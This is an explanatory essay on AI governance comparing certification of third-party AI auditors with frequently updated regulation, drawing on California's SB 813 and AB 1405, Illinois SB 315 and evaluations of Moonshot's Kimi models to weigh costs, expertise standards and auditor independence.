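# Certifying AI Auditors as an Alternative to Frequently Updated Regulation

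## What it means to certify auditors instead of updating the rules

Certifying AI auditors is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which a legislature writes lasting duties into law, and an authoritative body decides who is competent to judge whether companies meet them. Auditors are outside people or organizations that examine the AI systems and practices of a company, called the developer, and report a conclusion on which others can rely. The main alternative is dynamic regulation, in which a public authority sets the detailed rules itself and rewrites them often to follow the technology. Both approaches respond to the problem that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI progress, which Clark and Hadfield (2020) observed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an early proposal for private, licensed oversight of AI.

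### How a precise rule goes out of date

For example, lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models might identify them by the amount of computation used in training. However, a model's capability depends more closely on "effective compute", which Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) defines as the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature regulates every model trained with at least 100 units of computation, because only such models can help someone build a weapon, and that efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a developer needs only 100 ÷ 2³ = 12.5 units to reach the same capability, so the rule no longer covers every model that can help someone build a weapon.

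Size-based rules have met a related objection in practice. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, he objected that it tied strict standards to model size without adequately considering whether systems operated in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That complaint concerns the rule's aim more than its age, but the root is the same: a number stands in for a danger and tracks it badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, avoid a fixed number. They count a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the boundary moves as the technology does. (The state of the art, for auditing purposes, includes the best known tests and safeguards as well as the most advanced capabilities.)

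Under dynamic regulation, an agency would keep lowering the 100-unit threshold. Each time, it would have to notice that the old figure had failed, choose a new one and take it through the procedure for binding rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce that lists the usual steps in that procedure as notice and comment, evidentiary standards and judicial review. The Chamber valued these steps as safeguards, and an agency that shortens them to act faster gives up some of that protection.

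With certified auditors, the law could instead require developers to keep their safeguards adequate for what their models can do. An auditor would test the 12.5-unit model, find that it could help build a weapon, and judge the safeguards accordingly, without anyone having to amend the law first. But the law must still say which developers need an audit, and it tends to do so with a numerical threshold. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 315, covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that models above a threshold of computation should undergo testing by a qualified third party, which would bring back the original problem. Somebody must also keep the requirements for auditors up to date. Certification therefore moves much of the updating from the rules for developers to the rules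 for auditors and the auditors' own judgment. It is faster only if those adapt more quickly than a rule-making agency does.

### The chain of authority

The legislature first decides what developers owe the public, which developers the duty covers, who approves the auditors and what happens after a bad report. Clark and Hadfield suggest that government might set a measurable threshold, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. A legislature that writes in such general terms has to trust those who carry out the law to apply them as it intended.

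The licensing or accrediting body, which may be a government agency or an officially recognized private organization, decides who may audit, on what evidence and for how long. It has to trust that the evidence in an application predicts how the applicant will perform on a real case. Clark and Hadfield did not want governments to rely on that prediction. In their model, officials keep measuring results after granting a license, for instance by trying to break into systems that a licensee has approved, and suspend or revoke the license if the results are poor. An oversight body inspects auditors and can discipline them or withdraw their licenses. It may be the licensing body or a separate one. The best-known American example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by a 2002 statute after the Enron accounting scandal.

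The auditor decides what to examine, which tests to run, and whether the developer's practice meets the duty, given what AI can currently do. Unless the auditor checks everything directly, it has to take the developer's word for some of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels to show readers how much of the evidence was accepted this way.

The developer chooses how to meet the duty and, in many schemes, which auditor to hire. It has to trust the auditor to protect the confidential material it hands over. Unless the law gives that power to someone else, the developer also decides what to do about the findings, so an auditor can find a serious fault and still be unable to stop a release. Apollo Research, itself an auditing organization, concluded that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

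The public comes last in the chain of trust, along with customers, investors, insurers and courts. They decide whether to use a system, fund it, insure it or hold someone liable for it, but they usually see the least information about it. The Illinois bill gives the state's Attorney General access to audit reports, while the developer publishes a high-level summary. A reader of that summary has to trust everyone earlier in the chain, including an approving body whose work few people outside the field will ever look at.

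### Terms that are easy to confuse

Writers on the subject use "audit", "evaluation", "assessment" and "verification" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats them as closely related paradigms. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them more sharply. They define verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computation a company used, and evaluation as measuring or analyzing the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through evidence about an organization to give assurance that its claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. By these definitions, a test of whether a model can write malicious software is an evaluation. It becomes part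 of an audit when a qualified party uses the result, along with the company's records and safeguards, to judge the company against a stated requirement. Apollo Research, however, counts system evaluations as one of five categories of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance.

Audits also differ in who performs them, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the conventional division into three kinds. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A business partner, or someone the partner hires, conducts a second-party audit, typically to check compliance with a contract. An ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit, which is the kind that certification concerns. If the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterward,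 a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one.

Four words describe official or professional approval of an auditor:

- Accreditation is a formal finding by an authoritative body that an auditing organization is competent and impartial for a stated kind of audit.
- Auditor certification is a credential showing that an auditor, whether a person or an organization, meets a written standard of expertise.
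- Registration is entry on an official list.
- Licensing is legal permission to do the work, with penalties for anyone who does it without.

Raji and colleagues note that non-governmental bodies typically accredit, whereas the public sector licenses. Statutes do not always use the terms this way. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's AB 1405 requires auditors to supply information to a state agency, pay a fee and follow rules on independence, but the digest mentions no test of skill. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, so registration has the legal force of a license but not the test of competence that people expect a license to involve. It is useful to check whether any such scheme tests auditors' ability and whether they could lawfully work without its approval.

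An auditor's credential, which concerns the auditor's competence, is also different from an audit certificate, which is the auditor's statement that a developer's systems or practices met stated criteria at a stated time. An early version of California's SB 813 contained both. The Attorney General would have designated private organizations for renewable three-year terms, and those organizations would have certified AI models. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model then injured someone, the developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in court. If the state had approved a poor auditor, people injured by the models that auditor certified would therefore have faced a heavier burden of proof. In the enacted version, a state agency designates the organizations for "demonstrated expertise", and the digest no longer mentions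 certified models. Several US laws and bills use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI.

The two documents are based on two sets of requirements. The expertise standard lists the knowledge, skill and resources that an auditor must have. The audit criteria are the requirements against which the auditor judges a developer. Raji and colleagues point out a close parallel in financial auditing, where American auditors follow Generally Accepted Auditing Standards and the companies that prepare the accounts follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. The auditing standards are broader than an expertise standard because they cover conduct as well as competence. A new way for models to cause harm may make the audit criteria incomplete, while a new testing method may make the expertise standard outdated. One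 way to check whether an expertise standard works is a proficiency test, in which auditors examine a case whose faults the tester already knows.

### Where the idea came from

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, called their proposal a regulatory market. The government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. Because every regulator must achieve the same outcomes, they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not leniency. Besides auditing, they could impose technical requirements, collect fines, or analyze data from self-driving cars and modify the cars' algorithms. Hadfield and Clark restated the case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adding that markets bring knowledge from everyday practice into regulation.

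Raji and colleagues came to auditing from research on algorithms that had treated people unfairly in areas such as hiring, housing and policing. To learn what makes outside scrutiny effective, they compared 13 existing audit schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes. Ten were third-party schemes. In six of those, the audited party selects and pays the auditor, and all six require accreditation. Raji and colleagues recommended training, standardization and accreditation for AI auditors, found the evidence for licensing much more mixed, and warned that audits alone were unlikely to produce accountability. Their work shifted attention from whether to audit AI to how to design the institutions around the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues applied this approach to the most advanced AI developers. They called for an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" with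 power to revoke accreditation, and described auditing as a complement to regulation rather than a replacement.

Legislators took longer to reach the same point. An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year, but the enacted law did not include that duty. Other California bills lost similar provisions. Reviewing this record in July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards and with what accountability. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed that September, begin to build that framework, but their digests contain no general duty on developers to undergo an audit. Illinois legislators instead passed an annual audit requirement that relies on "generally accepted auditing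 standards", which hardly exist for AI. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill published in June 2026, would do both by licensing IVOs and requiring large frontier developers to retain one twice a year.

### What has to be true for it to work

Certifying auditors can work better than frequently rewriting the rules only if the auditors stay current. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. What testers measure can also become outdated. Raji and colleagues report that for years the US government's regular test of facial recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups. The testers had expertise and access, but they began measuring these differences only after outside researchers published their own audit.

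Certification also requires someone who can specify and verify an auditor's expertise. In 2022, Raji and colleagues wrote that it was unclear who was qualified to audit algorithms, and four years later the Center for Democracy and Technology still called it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This makes an expertise standard hard to write. Almost anyone can satisfy a vague standard, while one that names particular tests and tools will become outdated, much as the 100-unit threshold did.

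Finally, auditors have to remain independent. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. In a developer-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The typical danger is capture, in which the auditor comes to serve the company or the industry instead of the public. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that under their own proposal, a private regulator might help its clients cheat to keep their business. They also noted that many of the experts on AI's dangers work at the companies that build it, and hoped that some would leave to found regulatory firms. The recruits who know current systems best would then often be auditing their former colleagues.

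## Deciding what the law fixes and what auditors judge

Any regime that relies on certified auditors has to divide the work between the text of the law and the auditor's judgment. Consider a single duty, to prevent people from misusing an AI model for cyberattacks. A legislature could write it in at least three ways (the numbers are invented):

- Fixed score: a developer may not release a model that solves more than 50% of the tasks in a named hacking test.
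- Revised score: the same rule applies, but an agency reconsiders the test and the 50% limit every January 1 and July 1.
- State-of-the-art clause: a developer must protect each model with safeguards in line with the state of the art, and a licensed auditor decides before release whether it has done so.

### One duty through a jump in capability

Two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI show how each wording would have worked in practice. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed 99 days later, on October 23. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks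 from the newer model's training to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, so removing it eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

K3 was already a concern, even though it passes under the fixed score and K3.1 Pro fails. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its score on a different hacking test, ExploitBench, as only 32%, but in one of ten attempts K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would often be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and a developer that had passed the 50% rule would have had no legal reason to improve them.

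The rule also misclassifies some closed models. Leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but the two institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have the safeguards on. A limit of 50% on that test would therefore ban well-protected models and allow K3, even though the duty concerns what people can get a model to do.

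An agency revising the score twice a year could correct these mistakes, for example by adding the network attack to the test, but its timing would have been unlucky. The July 1 revision would have come 15 days before K3, and the next, on January 1, 2027, about eight weeks after Moonshot's planned release of K3.1 Pro's weights. A revision cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The agency might also have failed to anticipate the jump. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training (further training of an existing model), so an agency watching only for entirely new models would have had no warning.

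Under the state-of-the-art clause, an auditor could have objected to K3's safeguards in July whatever its score. K3.1 Pro is harder to judge. Compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model that scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro is slightly less capable of hacking, and its developer took a deliberate precaution. Compared with closed models, its protection is weak, because a developer cannot monitor use, filter requests or withdraw access once people run their own copies. Two competent auditors could both interpret "state of the art" reasonably and reach opposite conclusions. To prevent that, the law has to say whether auditors should compare an open model only with other open models or with models released in any way. It should also require the safeguards to be adequate, because a dangerous model can satisfy the clause if even the best known safeguards are poor.

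### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a numerical limit a rule and an open-ended phrase such as "in line with the state of the art" a standard. (This sense of "standard" is unrelated to the expertise standard for auditors.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterward. The distinction doesn't depend on the level of detail. A law with 50 score limits for 50 kinds of model is more complicated than a law with one limit, but it is still a rule.

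The timing affects who bears the costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because the authority has to work out the right answer in advance, while a standard typically costs more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterward. The authority bears the cost of creating a rule once, however many people it governs, but the cost of interpreting a standard recurs in every case. Rules therefore tend to suit common, uniform conduct, and standards tend to suit conduct that is rare and varied. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A crude limit that every developer understands may change more behavior than a sensible standard if nobody can predict how the standard will be applied.

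Licensed auditing falls between these two categories. The auditor decides what the clause requires after the legislature has written it but before the developer releases the model. The developer still pays for an expensive interpretation, but it gets an answer before anyone is hurt. Liability law leaves the question to a court after an injury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for private oversight bodies, acknowledges that some people consider liability both more effective and less intrusive than regulation. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but a court cannot recall an open-weight model after its release.

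### A comparison of costs

These ideas lead to a simple comparison. Frequently updated rules cost less than expert judgment when

revisions per year × cost per revision < audits per year × extra cost of judgment per audit.

The right-hand side counts only the extra cost because somebody has to check compliance under either approach. Judging whether safeguards are adequate takes more work than checking a score. Suppose that an agency revises its rules four times a year at $2 million each time. The result then depends on how many audits there are and how difficult they are, as these invented figures show:

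| Type of audit | Yearly cost of updating rules | Yearly extra cost of expert judgment | Cheaper approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 audits of frontier models, $300,000 extra each | $8 million | $3.6 million | Auditors |
| 5,000 audits of routine systems, $10,000 extra each | $8 million | $50 million | Updated rules |

For frontier models, using auditors is cheaper than updating the rules up to 26 audits a year. For routine systems, the costs are equal at 800 audits. These figures assume four rule revisions a year. With two, updating costs $4 million and the limit for frontier audits falls to 13. With monthly revisions, updating costs $24 million and the limit rises to almost 80. Expert judgment is therefore most attractive when there are few developers and the technology changes quickly, which roughly describes frontier AI. It is much less attractive in cases such as thousands of similar hiring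 tools.

The calculation excludes the cost of licensing auditors, updating their expertise standard and inspecting their work. If these tasks together cost more than $4.4 million a year, the advantage for frontier models disappears. The calculation also excludes what developers spend on preparing for a judgment they cannot predict. However, auditors may learn from one case to the next, so the extra cost of each audit could fall.

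Above all, the formula omits the cost of errors. Suppose a dangerous model that is wrongly approved causes $1 billion of damage. The $4.4 million that auditors save on frontier models is only 0.44% of that, so auditors would be the more expensive choice if they were half a percentage point more likely each year than updated rules to let such a model through. If they were half a percentage point less likely, their advantage would more than double. Twelve audits a year are far too few to reveal a difference of that size. The formula also omits the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless model.

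The two approaches also tend to produce different kinds of errors. An outdated rule applies the same error to every developer until somebody changes it. Auditors' mistakes are more likely to vary from case to case, so one auditor may notice what another missed, but that benefit shrinks if they all use the same tests. If a single release could cause the harm, even one lenient mistake may be enough to allow it.

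### The case for regulatory markets

In Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, licensed private regulators would do more than audit. They would compete to achieve outcomes set by government. Existing performance-based regulation also sets goals instead of methods, but typically leaves the methods to the regulated companies. *Regulatory Markets* proposes that independent regulators translate the government's outcomes into technical requirements. For the cyberattack duty, one licensed regulator might require developers to filter their training data, while another might require them to keep the weights private and monitor users. Either approach would be acceptable if it kept harm within the government's limit.

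In Clark and Hadfield's argument, public officials have the authority to decide how much harm society should accept, but they are poorly placed to choose among rapidly changing technical methods. Private regulators can change a method without waiting for a new law, and Clark and Hadfield rely on the outcomes required by law to keep these regulators from competing to be the most lenient.

Much therefore depends on whether government can measure the outcome. *Regulatory Markets* gives the example of a minimum level of consumers' access to credit, which officials can measure. Successful cyberattacks are harder to count, since attackers conceal their work and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. For rare disasters, there may be no record until it is too late. Government could set a target for something it can measure instead, such as a test score, but that brings back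 the problem of outdated rules. If it used a broad principle, the private regulator would have to decide much of what the principle means, and officials would find it harder to prove that the regulator had failed. The proposal is more convincing for frequent, visible harms than for the most severe risks of frontier models.

### How specific a requirement should be

A legislature does not have to choose one approach for everything. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat specificity as a spectrum, with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" at one end and detailed instructions at the other, and recommend choosing a point on it separately for each requirement. They propose four questions for setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

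- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the purpose of the rule?

Further questions help decide whether the legislature, an agency or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the details. These are what expertise and incentives each body has, how often the requirement needs updating, how burdensome updating it is, and whether the higher bodies can supervise those below them.

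Schuett and colleagues conclude that requirements for preventing misuse should stay quite abstract, even in voluntary standards, because the best techniques are likely to change. For several years, developers mainly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human feedback. Later research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behavior may work better. A law that had required the older method would have discouraged the newer one. Schuett and colleagues would instead let standard-setting bodies specify an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. That objective works less well for open-weight models, since people who control their own copy can retrain it or remove its filters without a jailbreak.

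Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly building up the government's own expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific as good practices emerge. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. They also want regulators eventually to be able to judge companies' practices without outside help, which makes private auditors partly a temporary substitute for expertise the government lacks.

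Government has since become better at some of this work. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 one week after the model's release and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of K3's overall cyber capability came from a single test with 41 tasks. Even so, public bodies can evidently measure a new model quickly, though turning the measurement into a binding limit takes longer. This weakens the argument that only private experts can keep up, but not the argument against putting the numbers in the law.

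Requirements can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. The Three Mile Island accident helped show that these could not prevent major accidents, yet many people found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulators relied more on principles. As Schuett and colleagues point out, nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators, by contrast, are starting out with less knowledge than the industry.

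### Objections and replies

Even an expert auditor needs a standard to judge against. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) stresses that an audit compares practice with a specific standard and is not an open-ended investigation. Its example is Rana Plaza, a factory building whose collapse in 2013 killed 1,134 workers. The inspection company TÜV India had audited the facility against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure. A better-qualified auditor applying the same code would still have had no duty to examine the structure. Narrow laws can cause the same problem. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

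Supporters of certified auditors can reply that this is a reason to write the duty around the result. A duty to keep workers safe covers the walls of the factory, and a duty to prevent cyberattacks covers methods that nobody has listed yet. The law could also oblige auditors to report serious dangers that fall outside the agreed criteria. This answers the objection only in part, because under a broad duty alone, an auditor could choose criteria that the client already meets. The law therefore has to specify who must set and publish the audit criteria before the audit begins.

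A deeper objection is that private bodies would be making public policy. Whether the benefits of an open-weight model with K3.1 Pro's abilities justify the risk depends on values as much as engineering. An agency that settled this with a new rule would normally have to hear from the public and defend its reasons in court, but an auditor who settles it by interpreting "state of the art" may do neither. Schuett and colleagues note a related weakness in principles, which shift some responsibility to the companies that interpret them and can leave nobody clearly accountable.

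Setting the outcomes and licensing the auditors gives government real control only if the legislature settles the main value judgments itself. It could decide, for example, that open models must leave no more risk of serious misuse than closed ones, and let auditors determine whether a particular model meets that condition. The division between the legislature's decisions and the auditors' will never be perfectly clean, since even choosing a test involves a view about which harms matter. Requiring auditors to publish their reasoning, and letting a public body overrule their interpretation, would at least open those choices to challenge.

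Developers lose some legal certainty as well. A company can check a 50% limit before it spends money on a release, but it cannot be sure how an auditor will read "in line with the state of the art". Frontier developers may have the lawyers and money to cope with this uncertainty, but a small company may not. Still, Schuett and colleagues observe that companies may find a long list of technical requirements expensive to follow and a simple principle fairly easy. Frequently revised rules also give certainty only until the next revision, so a developer could train a model under one limit and have to release it under another.

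An early opinion from the auditor would reduce the uncertainty. So would a presumption of conformity, as in European Union law, where a company that follows an officially recognized technical standard is presumed to comply with the law. But an outdated standard would keep protecting companies until someone replaced it. A legislature could limit that damage by making the presumption expire on a fixed date, or as soon as an auditor reports a serious danger that the standard does not cover.

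Faveri and Auld also warn that competition among auditors may start a race to the bottom, with companies favoring the auditors who ask the fewest questions. Clark and Hadfield's safeguard is the threat of losing a license. That threat is weakest where outcomes are hardest to observe, because a lenient auditor and a careful one may have identical records for years until a serious failure occurs. Later evidence on lenient auditors comes mainly from other industries. As a partial remedy, Faveri and Auld suggest that public regulators could help raise audit standards over time, so even a private market needs a capable public authority.

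### Combining rules and judgment

A law can reduce many of these problems by using rules for some decisions and auditors for others. In the simplest combination, a score determines which models need a thorough audit, and the auditor judges whether their safeguards are adequate. An error in the score then does less harm. Under the original 50% rule, a limit set too low would ban a safe model, but here it would cause an unnecessary audit, which costs an extra $300,000 in the earlier example. Lawmakers can therefore set the limit cautiously and revise it less often. A limit set too high would still let a dangerous model through without a thorough audit. K3, for instance, would have stayed below 50%, so the law would also need other triggers, such as completing a simulated network attack even once.

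Another combination has a public body set the criteria and auditors apply them. California's SB 813, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2026, would have a commission publish minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards that reflect emerging best practices. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, and the commission would have to review all its standards at least once a year. The 99 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro could easily have fallen between two yearly reviews. But the advanced standards would also have to cover reasonably foreseeable risks and the adequacy of a company's safeguards, which would leave auditors room to respond to a new model before the next review.

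The balance can also change with experience. When auditors have reached the same conclusion in many cases, an agency could turn it into a rule, so that later developers can apply it at lower cost and auditors can spend their time on newer problems. This would fit both Kaplow's reasoning about costs and Schuett and colleagues' expectation that requirements will become more specific. But companies may then treat the written minimum as all that the law requires, or find ways to exploit it. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming specific rules. The general duty should therefore still apply to developers that meet every specific rule, and auditors should have the authority to fail those that breach it.

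## Choosing who licenses the auditors

Auditors can use authority of this kind only after someone has decided who counts as an auditor, and American lawmakers have not settled on one answer. By December 2026, California had created two lists of auditors, one compulsory and one optional. Illinois legislators had passed a duty to hire an auditor without saying who qualifies. Two members of Congress had drafted a national license, and six leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors of their own choosing. There is also a proposal for an industry-run standards body. These options differ in the following ways:

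| Option | What an auditor must show | What approval allows | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| State registry (California's AB 1405) | A filing, a fee and compliance with conduct rules | Selling and performing audits of compliance with state law | A report from an auditor whom the state can remove |
| State designation (California's SB 813) | Expertise, methods and independence, as judged by a state agency | Use of an official title | A report from an auditor with a stronger credential |
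| Federal licensing (draft Great American AI Act) | Qualifications set by a federal center | Performing audits that the law would require | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Industry-run body | Whatever the body's rules demand | Whatever members or the law reserve for approved auditors | A common standard that developers help to write |
| No qualification rule (Illinois SB 315, White House accord) | Whatever the developer accepts | Nothing, because no approval exists | A free choice of auditor |

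How strict a license can be depends on what auditors and developers gain from it. Few auditors will pay to take a hard test if passing brings them no extra work, and few developers will pay more for a licensed auditor if they are free to use any auditor. A legislature that wants a strict license therefore has to attach a benefit to it. California's legislators initially tried to do this but later dropped the idea.

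### How California's designation scheme shrank

SB 813 was a bill about occupational therapists' records until State Senator Jerry McNerney amended it on March 26, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. His new text had the Attorney General designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to present a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified at an acceptable level, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting autonomously. A designated body would also have withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met its requirements.

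The reward for developers was protection in court. The digests at CalMatters show that certification was originally an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage. Legislators later weakened the defense to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a certified model controlled a warehouse robot that injured a worker, the developer could have used the original defense by proving that the model was certified on the day of the accident. Under the later version, the worker could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless. Either version gave developers a reason to pay for an audit that no law required.

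By January 2026, the bill had dropped the court protection. A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would choose the private bodies, which the bill renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Senate's floor analysis names Fathom, an organization that promotes the IVO model, as the bill's source. In June, legislators moved the planned commission to another agency and expanded its duties. Its seven members were to include people from a large and a small AI business, an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, an accountancy official and the Attorney General. They would write minimum standards for ordinary auditors and advanced standards for IVOs to apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors".

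The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported this version because a standing commission would update the technical requirements, which might become obsolete before they took effect if they were written into the statute. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about AI in health care, finance, transportation and every other field to maintain standards for all of them. It argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. That is a fair objection to the commission's size, but a process that takes many years would also fail to keep up with AI.

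Encode, an AI advocacy group that supported the bill on condition of changes, worried that one branch of government could dominate the commission, because the governor would have appointed most of its members. McNerney agreed to give the Assembly's Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. At the same hearing, on July 1, the committee considering the bill proposed requiring the commission to review standards "regularly" rather than "at least annually", since it might otherwise be in a constant state of review as its standards multiplied. Dynamic regulation has the same problem, because somebody must keep each additional detailed standard current.

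Legislators then removed the commission, and with it the appointments that Encode had won. The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its governance or funding.

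The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This partly answers the Chamber's point about expertise, since the agency can draw on many more than seven people. It also gives the companies a say in choosing who will examine them. Requiring engineers from competing companies offers some protection, because they may object to a rule that favors a rival, but it offers less protection against a lenient rule that would suit all the companies.

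The final law lacks the Attorney General's role, the fixed term, the certification of models, the special protection in court, the commission and both sets of safety standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Auditors may seek designation as a mark of quality, but the law does not require any company to hire an IVO or reserve any work for IVOs.

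A fixed three-year term would have been long for AI, but it would have forced each IVO to show again that it was competent. Under the final law, which has no fixed term, an IVO with outdated methods keeps its title until the agency acts. The agency will receive a yearly description of those methods, and it may suspend an IVO for failing to follow appropriate standards or for conduct that casts doubt on its competence. How well this keeps auditors current will depend largely on whether the agency has staff who can recognize an outdated test from its description.

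### What registration requires

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, comes closer to a license because its public registry, run by the same agency, will be compulsory from 2029. According to the final text at CalMatters, an auditor has to file:

- its name and contact details
- the state laws under which it audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
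- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

A firm with experienced model testers and a firm that has never tested a model could both complete this filing and receive a registration number to display in their advertising. The registry must carry a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but a company comparing two advertisements may still take the numbers as a sign of endorsement.

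The law does require an audit team to have, collectively, the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialized expertise the subject demands. But each auditor judges for itself whether its team qualifies, and the agency would normally investigate only after a complaint. The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so it could use regulation to make the registry much more like a real license without new legislation. That would bring back the slow procedure for binding rules, although the rules would apply to auditors rather than developers.

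Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, and their reports must disclose what they did not examine and what evidence they could not obtain. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans job-seeking only during the audit, so a developer can offer its auditor a job the day after receiving the report.

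The law treats licensed accountants and their firms separately. If they comply with their own profession's rules, they count as meeting the law's requirements for reports, independence and competence. California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids imposing two sets of rules on people who already have a regulator. But the board has much less experience with AI models than with financial records, so it may need outside help to judge a complaint that an accounting firm ran a useless hacking test.

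The duty to register is also narrow, covering only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but does not assess compliance with a California statute, probably would not need to register. The registry may therefore not cover some of the work for which expertise matters most.

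Even a simple registry could cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is what the Government Operations Agency estimated for the July 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. If 50 auditors registered (an invented number) and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a new research group. The estimate is also higher than the $4.4 million that auditors saved in the earlier invented comparison with updated rules for frontier models. The comparison is rough, because the registry would cover auditors of many kinds of AI and legislators have since changed the bill, but administrative costs could use up much of the saving.

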